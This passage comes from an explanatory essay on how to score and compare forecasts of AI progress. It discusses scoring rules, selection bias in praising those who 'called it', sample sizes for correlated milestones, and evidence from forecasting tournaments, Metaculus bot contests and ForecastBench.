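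Both tools need many forecasts in each group. Suppose a panelist gives ten milestones ten different probabilities and the grader puts each in its own group. Each group then has only one event, which either happened or didn't, so the discrimination term is as high as it can be regardless of the forecaster's skill. Wider groups reduce this problem, but the three parts then add up only approximately to the overall score. With a dozen AI milestones, it is better to publish the overall score and the list of forecasts than to claim that someone discriminates well.

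### Honest, accurate and useful

People use "good forecast" to mean different things. In a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?*, Allan Murphy distinguished three:

- The forecast matches what the forecaster believes (he called this consistency).
- It matches what happens (quality).
- It helps someone make a better decision (value).

A forecast can be honest, accurate or useful without being the other two. Some superforecasters may have reported exactly what they believed about Olympiad gold, but the group's median of 2.3% was a poor guide to what happened. An accurate forecast has no value to a ministry that would prepare regardless of the number. Vic, the adviser who reports a risk just high enough to trigger safeguards, gives a useful forecast that isn't honest.

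Proper scoring rules encourage honesty and measure accuracy, but a forecast's value depends on who uses it. US officials issue hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge are expected, so accuracy at that range matters most for warnings. If a safety law takes three years to pass, lawmakers need forecasts made at least three years ahead, and there is hardly any evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are at that range. Panels could at least ask the people who use their forecasts what decision they face, when they must make it and what probability would change their minds.

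Honesty and value can also conflict. The hurricane center tracks how much its forecasts for the same moment change from one issue to the next, because stable forecasts are easier to plan around. Its official four- and five-day forecasts are steadier than those of most models it compares them with. This is an advantage if the forecasters are filtering out noise, but a forecaster who makes only half of a justified revision to look steady is no longer reporting what they believe. AI forecasters face the same temptation, since a median AGI date that moves by five years between surveys looks unreliable even when the news justifies the change.

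### Praise for people who called it

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. If forecasts are evaluated only then, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, a problem Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They point to the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and to the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

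In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Lerch and colleagues compared three forecasters. The first knew about a factor that explained a third of the variation in outcomes. The second knew only how outcomes varied in the long run. The third, whom they call the extremist, had the same information as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS, all cases, high thresholds only |
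|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run pattern | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but comes first when the grader keeps only the highest outcomes. The log score has the same problem. Giving dramatic outcomes extra weight, instead of dropping the rest, also distorts forecasts. If a breakthrough counts ten times as much as a year without one, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%.

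This bias also makes good forecasters look too cautious. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If managers check the forecast only on such days, it will usually look too low, even if it is well calibrated. Similarly, articles about AI breakthroughs that experts failed to foresee are weak evidence that experts underestimate AI in general. The AI Digest survey is better evidence because its questions were fixed in advance. Its median forecast was too low on five of the six quantities in the skill table, though two of those misses were very small.

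The remedy is in the last column of the table. The grader keeps every case but counts only the thresholds that matter:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) on each threshold z. The Bureau of Meteorology's score for pending events puts the weight on early dates. Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on thresholds above the 95th percentile. With this weighting, the extremist ranks last again, because the forecasts of extreme values in ordinary cases now count toward the score.

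For AI, the threshold could be a set amount of growth in one year. Suppose three people forecast each year for ten years whether the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow more than 16-fold that year, and it does so once. Wes says 60% every year and Yan says 15%. Zoe says 10% in the nine ordinary years and 40% in the year it happens.

| | Brier score, year of the jump | Brier score, all ten years |
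|---|---|---|
| Wes | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Yan | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Zoe | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Over ten years, Zoe is the best forecaster and Wes the worst, but a journalist looking for whoever called the jump would pick Wes. Yan also did better than Wes overall, although he never gave the jump more than a 15% chance.

This method requires forecasts from the ordinary years, which pundits often haven't made. Lerch and colleagues also consider it sound to select people by what they predicted instead of by what happened. For example, someone could collect every prediction of a major AI breakthrough within two years and count how many came true. Without such a list, it is hard to tell insight from luck. If 1,000 people each make a different bold prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right and seem insightful.

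Praise is more justified when the outcome was quite predictable to people who understood the subject. In the simulation, the extremist stops winning once the informed forecaster knows enough about what drives the outcomes. AI milestones don't seem to be that predictable yet.

Threshold weighting can also make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The informed forecaster's weighted score is barely better than that of the forecaster who knew only the long-run pattern (0.018 against 0.019), so a small sample could easily reverse their order. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary log score over all cases was often better at identifying the right forecast, even when the sample was chosen with extremes in mind. Weighting makes sense when a decision depends on extreme outcomes, but it isn't a quicker way to find out who understands AI.

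### Doing without daily repetition

A weather service can test a new kind of forecast before anyone relies on it. The hurricane center began making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but did not publish them until 2003. It has made six- and seven-day forecasts since 2018 without distributing them to the public. Two seasons are enough for hundreds of checks. A panel that tested its 15-year AI forecasts this way would wait 15 years for the first result.

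Weather services can also get more test cases by forecasting past dates. ECMWF runs its current system on dates from the previous 20 years, as if the outcomes were still unknown. This works for a statistical model of AI progress, which a researcher can fit to data up to 2022 and test on 2025. It also works for AI forecasters if they have no information from after the cutoff date, which is hard to guarantee. It doesn't work for people, who can't forget what happened. Even ECMWF has to be careful with these tests. The apparent skill of its forecasts for past dates jumped in 2020–21, mainly because the center started them from better data on past weather.

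Forecast revisions can be checked without waiting for an outcome. ECMWF already measures how much its forecasts for the same day change from one day's run to the next. For a probability p, the squared changes should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p) if the forecaster uses new information correctly. Someone who moves from 30% to 50% and back twice has squared changes totalling 0.16 but is no more certain than at the start. On one question, this could be a reasonable response to conflicting news, but if it happens on most questions, the forecaster is overreacting.

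A panel that repeats its questions about 2040 every year could start running this test within a few years. The test can identify forecasters who overreact to headlines, and a long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. But someone who ignores the news and says 30% every year would pass.

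## How much a few linked outcomes can show

Once milestones start to resolve, one forecaster will have a lower average penalty than another, but with a few dozen milestones luck is often enough to explain the lead.

### Two forecasters and 190 questions

Suppose Olga gives every milestone on a list a 60% chance, Quinn gives each 40%, and 60% is right. When a milestone happens, Olga's Brier score is 0.16 and Quinn's is 0.36. When it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Olga therefore gains 0.20 on 60% of the milestones and loses 0.20 on the other 40%, for an average lead of 0.04 per question.

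That lead is small compared with how much it varies. If two people forecast p and b, and the true chance is q, then Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(p − b)². For Olga and Quinn this is 0.0384, which means a standard deviation of 0.196, about five times the average lead. The number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (average lead)² = 7.85 × 0.0384 / 0.0016 = 188

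The 1.96 is the number of standard errors the lead must reach to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin that gives Olga an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. She expects about 114 of the 190 milestones to happen, and she needs at least 109 for a significant lead.

With only 12 milestones, Olga has a two in three chance of leading and about a one in six chance of trailing. (Otherwise they tie.)

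The requirement changes quickly with the size of the disagreement:

| Forecasts (the first is right) | Average lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.16 | 41 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 188 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.01 | 777 |
| 8.6% and 2.3% | 0.004 | 622 |

The last row uses the two groups' forecasts of Olympiad gold. If milestones like that one really had an 8.6% chance, it would take over 600 of them to show reliably that the experts' forecast was better.

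These figures also assume that one forecaster is exactly right. If the true chance is 55%, Olga is still closer than Quinn, but she needs 777 questions instead of 188. Switching to the log score doesn't help in this example, because she gains or loses 0.41 relative to Quinn on every question, so the test gives the same result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get smaller numbers by using a one-sided test, which only looks for a lead in one direction and would reduce the 188 questions to 148. Even so, they estimate that detecting an AI agent whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market price takes about 350 questions.

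### When one cause drives the answers

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about AI milestones mostly aren't, because if progress is faster than expected, many of the milestones arrive early.

If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions give as much information about Olga's average lead as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 190 questions count for 190/38.8, or about five. Adding more questions hardly helps, since the number can never go above 1/ρ, which is also five. A list of 12 milestones already counts for almost four.

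The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but it isn't extreme. It would arise if AI progress were equally likely to be slow, with 38% of the listed milestones happening, or fast, with 82% happening. Each milestone still has a 60% chance overall, so Olga's forecasts are still right. But if progress is slow, fewer than half the milestones happen and Quinn wins, so on a long enough list Olga loses half the time. A test on 190 questions that ignored the correlation would show Quinn to be significantly better about 46% of the time.

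The damage is this large because Olga's forecasts are higher than Quinn's on every question, which is how people who expect fast progress differ from people who expect slow progress. If hers were higher on half the questions and lower on the other half, the effect of the pace of progress on her lead would mostly cancel out. "Will AI reach this score in mathematics before it reaches that score in computer use?" depends much less on the overall pace than "Will AI reach this score by 2030?" Organizers who include some questions of the first kind could learn who understands the differences between areas of AI, even if they can't yet learn who is right about the speed.

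### Pairing and resampling

The simplest way to learn more from a short list of questions is a paired test, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference between their scores on each one. Suppose one person always says 90%, another always says 80%, and the true probability is 90%. If they answered separate lists, each would need about 7,000 questions to show the difference reliably. On a shared list, they need 283. An unexpected outcome worsens both scores, so the difference between them varies much less than the scores do.

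Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes the difficulty they share, but not the effect of the pace of AI progress, which helps forecasters who expected that pace and hurts those who didn't. To account for this effect, the grader can resample whole groups of linked outcomes.

Ordinary resampling, or bootstrapping, draws a new list at random from the actual questions, with repeats allowed, and calculates the lead on it. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the leads gives a confidence interval. Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, so with 190 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about six times too narrow. Drawing whole groups of questions that share a cause, such as all the mathematics questions from one year, corrects this because the interval then reflects how much the lead varies from group to group.

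If 190 questions fall into ten unrelated groups of 19, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each group, they count for about 41 independent questions, compared with about five if all 190 were correlated at 0.2. The grader has to decide which questions belong together, preferably before seeing any scores. With only a handful of groups, an interval calculated by resampling the groups still tends to be too narrow. If every question depends on the pace of AI, there is only one group, and resampling groups can't produce an interval.

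Later years can add new groups of outcomes, as long as each year's surprise is independent of the others'. If LEAP's 60 to 70 questions a year were all milestones like Olga and Quinn's, with a correlation of 0.2 within each year and none between years, each year would count for about five independent questions, and reaching 190 would take roughly 40 years.

Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having only a few linked outcomes. Resampling the forecasters shows how a different group might have done on the same questions, but not how the same group would have done if AI had developed differently.

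### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of AI forecasts made more than a year or two ahead. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, made their forecasts between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the longest horizon among them was about three years.

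The AI questions brought the biggest surprises. On four of them the institute compared the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
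| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. How strongly that favors them depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the four were independent, the ratios multiply to 65, and someone who had trusted the groups equally should now put 98% of their trust in the experts. If the four were completely linked, so that the least likely outcome happened only when the others did, only the Olympiad result counts, and the experts' share is 79%, as before.

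The right figure depends on the probability each group would have given to all four happening. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. But a superforecaster who thought the four were completely linked would have said 2.3%, which scores better than the 1 in 500 from an expert who thought they were independent. A panel could settle this by asking one more question, such as "How likely is it that at least three of these four will happen?"

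Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that climate technology progressed more slowly than forecast, while AI progressed faster. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological progress in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so the near-tie reflects the mix of questions as much as the forecasters' skill.

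The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Individual forecasters beat neither. This counts less against them because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat. The participants beat a sample of the educated public by 1.82 standard deviations. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than "no change", but they weren't better than the trend rule.

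The tournament's most important result for long-horizon forecasting is that none of the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that short-run accuracy is irrelevant. A score on 38 partly linked questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would then show up as 0.2, and one of 0.2 as 0.1. Even with all 169 participants in the analysis, the study would miss the true correlation of 0.4 about a quarter of the time and the true correlation of 0.2 about three quarters of the time. The result does rule out a link strong enough for a government to simply adopt the long-run views of the most accurate people.

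### Has the fast camp won?

Since the tournament, several comparisons have found that forecasters were still too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and his own forecasts with 18 months of events. Some of his examples:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
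| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

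Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the LEAP panel's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium problem by about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

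The misses are too large for measurement problems to explain, and their direction is clear. As with pending milestones, though, the comparison is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low before that date but not too high. Todd notes that his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

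Counting each of Todd's misses separately exaggerates the evidence, because several came from one judgment about the pace of progress. By his account, he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or return to the old rate, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the two. Someone who had assumed the faster trend would continue would have been right on all of those questions, also because of a single judgment.

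People who expected fast progress made better forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Concluding that they understand AI better, or that their forecasts for 2040 deserve more trust, is a bigger step, and it depends on how likely each camp thought this pace was. If the fast camp had given it a 60% chance and the slow camp 40%, the evidence would favor the fast camp by 1.5 to 1, whether the pace carried five benchmarks past their forecasts or fifty. If the slow camp had given it 2%, the ratio would be 30 to 1. The same reasoning would apply if progress stalled for two years and the slow camp claimed to have been right.

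Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment, in the 2022 tournament and again on the LEAP panel. These aren't three independent tests, because the periods overlap and the results reflect the same trend. But by 2025 everyone could see the earlier misses, so forecasters who still predicted progress that was too slow had failed to correct for a known error. That failure is better evidence about how they forecast than another ten benchmarks from the same year would be. Todd says he corrected his own approach by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

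### Many questions, short horizons

Other studies have far more questions, but on shorter horizons or on subjects other than AI.

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting bots compete with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May, a horizon of at most a few months. A team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than ten professionals, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to +2.37. The tournament would have needed about 17 times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

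*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. A year earlier, the same comparison had put the bots 20 points behind, far more than luck could plausibly explain. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a change of that size but not to rank the best forecasters of 2026.

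*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, *PNAS*, October 2026), the largest study, covers about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life. They improved after that mainly because forecasters got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

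The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology. This could be consistent with the 2022 tournament and Todd's comparison, despite the apparent conflict, because "technology" is much broader than AI benchmarks. Market questions also tend to be about whether something dramatic will happen by a near deadline, and usually it doesn't. A forecaster could overestimate the chance that a company will release its product by June and underestimate benchmark scores two years away.

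A million questions also provide less evidence than a million independent ones would, since many contracts can depend on the same event. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, groups them by event and finds that calibration varies with subject and horizon. Average calibration over all horizons, most of them short, is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a ten-year forecast.

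| Evidence | Questions | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | 38, some on AI | Up to 3 years |
| Todd | About ten quantities, nearly all on AI | Up to about 18 months |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 297 on many subjects | Up to 5 months |
| Dickerson and colleagues | About a million on many subjects | Hours to years |

Hardly any of this evidence comes from forecasts made more than five years ahead. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold all opened in 2020 or later, so among the four platforms in the million-question study, only Metaculus could have much older forecasts. The 2022 tournament's questions for 2030 resolve eight years after people answered them. They will be among the first real tests of AI forecasts that far ahead, although many will again depend on the pace of progress.

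Grant forecasts and old predictions offer partial help. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) looked at forecasts that staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made about grant results, and found that longer horizons didn't hurt accuracy. This may be because people choose safer things to predict when the date is far away. Many old predictions are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable.

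### Adjusting for difficulty

When forecasters answer different questions, a grader can try to correct for how hard the questions were. This matters for long-running comparisons, because people and AI models come and go while the questions keep changing. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, ranks them with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. The usual way to make such an adjustment is to treat every penalty as a sum:

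penalty = forecaster's average level + question's difficulty + chance

A computer finds the levels and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then ranks forecasters by level.

Suppose Olga answers one set of questions and scores 0.10, and Quinn answers another and scores 0.18. An AI model that answered both sets scored 0.12 on Olga's and 0.22 on Quinn's. Quinn's set was apparently harder by 0.10, so his adjusted score is 0.08, better than Olga's 0.10. If everyone had answered every question, the adjustment would not change the ranking.

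The method needs enough forecasters who answered both sets of questions, or a chain of forecasters that connects the sets. It also assumes that a hard question is harder for everyone by the same amount, and that the forecasters who link the sets are equally skilled on both. If the AI model in the example was bad at the topics in Quinn's set, that set will look harder than it is and Quinn will get too much credit.

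*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, used this kind of score and concluded that the gap between the best AI models and elite human forecasters had probably closed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate databases, and that the models may be copying market prices. Difficulty adjustment can make scores from different question sets more comparable, but it can't resolve that objection because it can't make sports and weather questions test judgment about new situations.

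The assumption of equal difficulty is least plausible for AI milestones. Suppose that every milestone on a list happens in a fast year and none happens in a slow year. Someone who says 80% each time has a Brier score of 0.04 in the fast year and 0.64 in the slow one, while someone who says 20% has the opposite scores. If equal numbers of both kinds of forecaster answer each year, the average score is 0.34 in both years, so the years look equally difficult and the adjustment does not affect the ranking. If two newcomers both say 80% each time, the one who joins in the fast year will rank far above the one who joins in the slow year.
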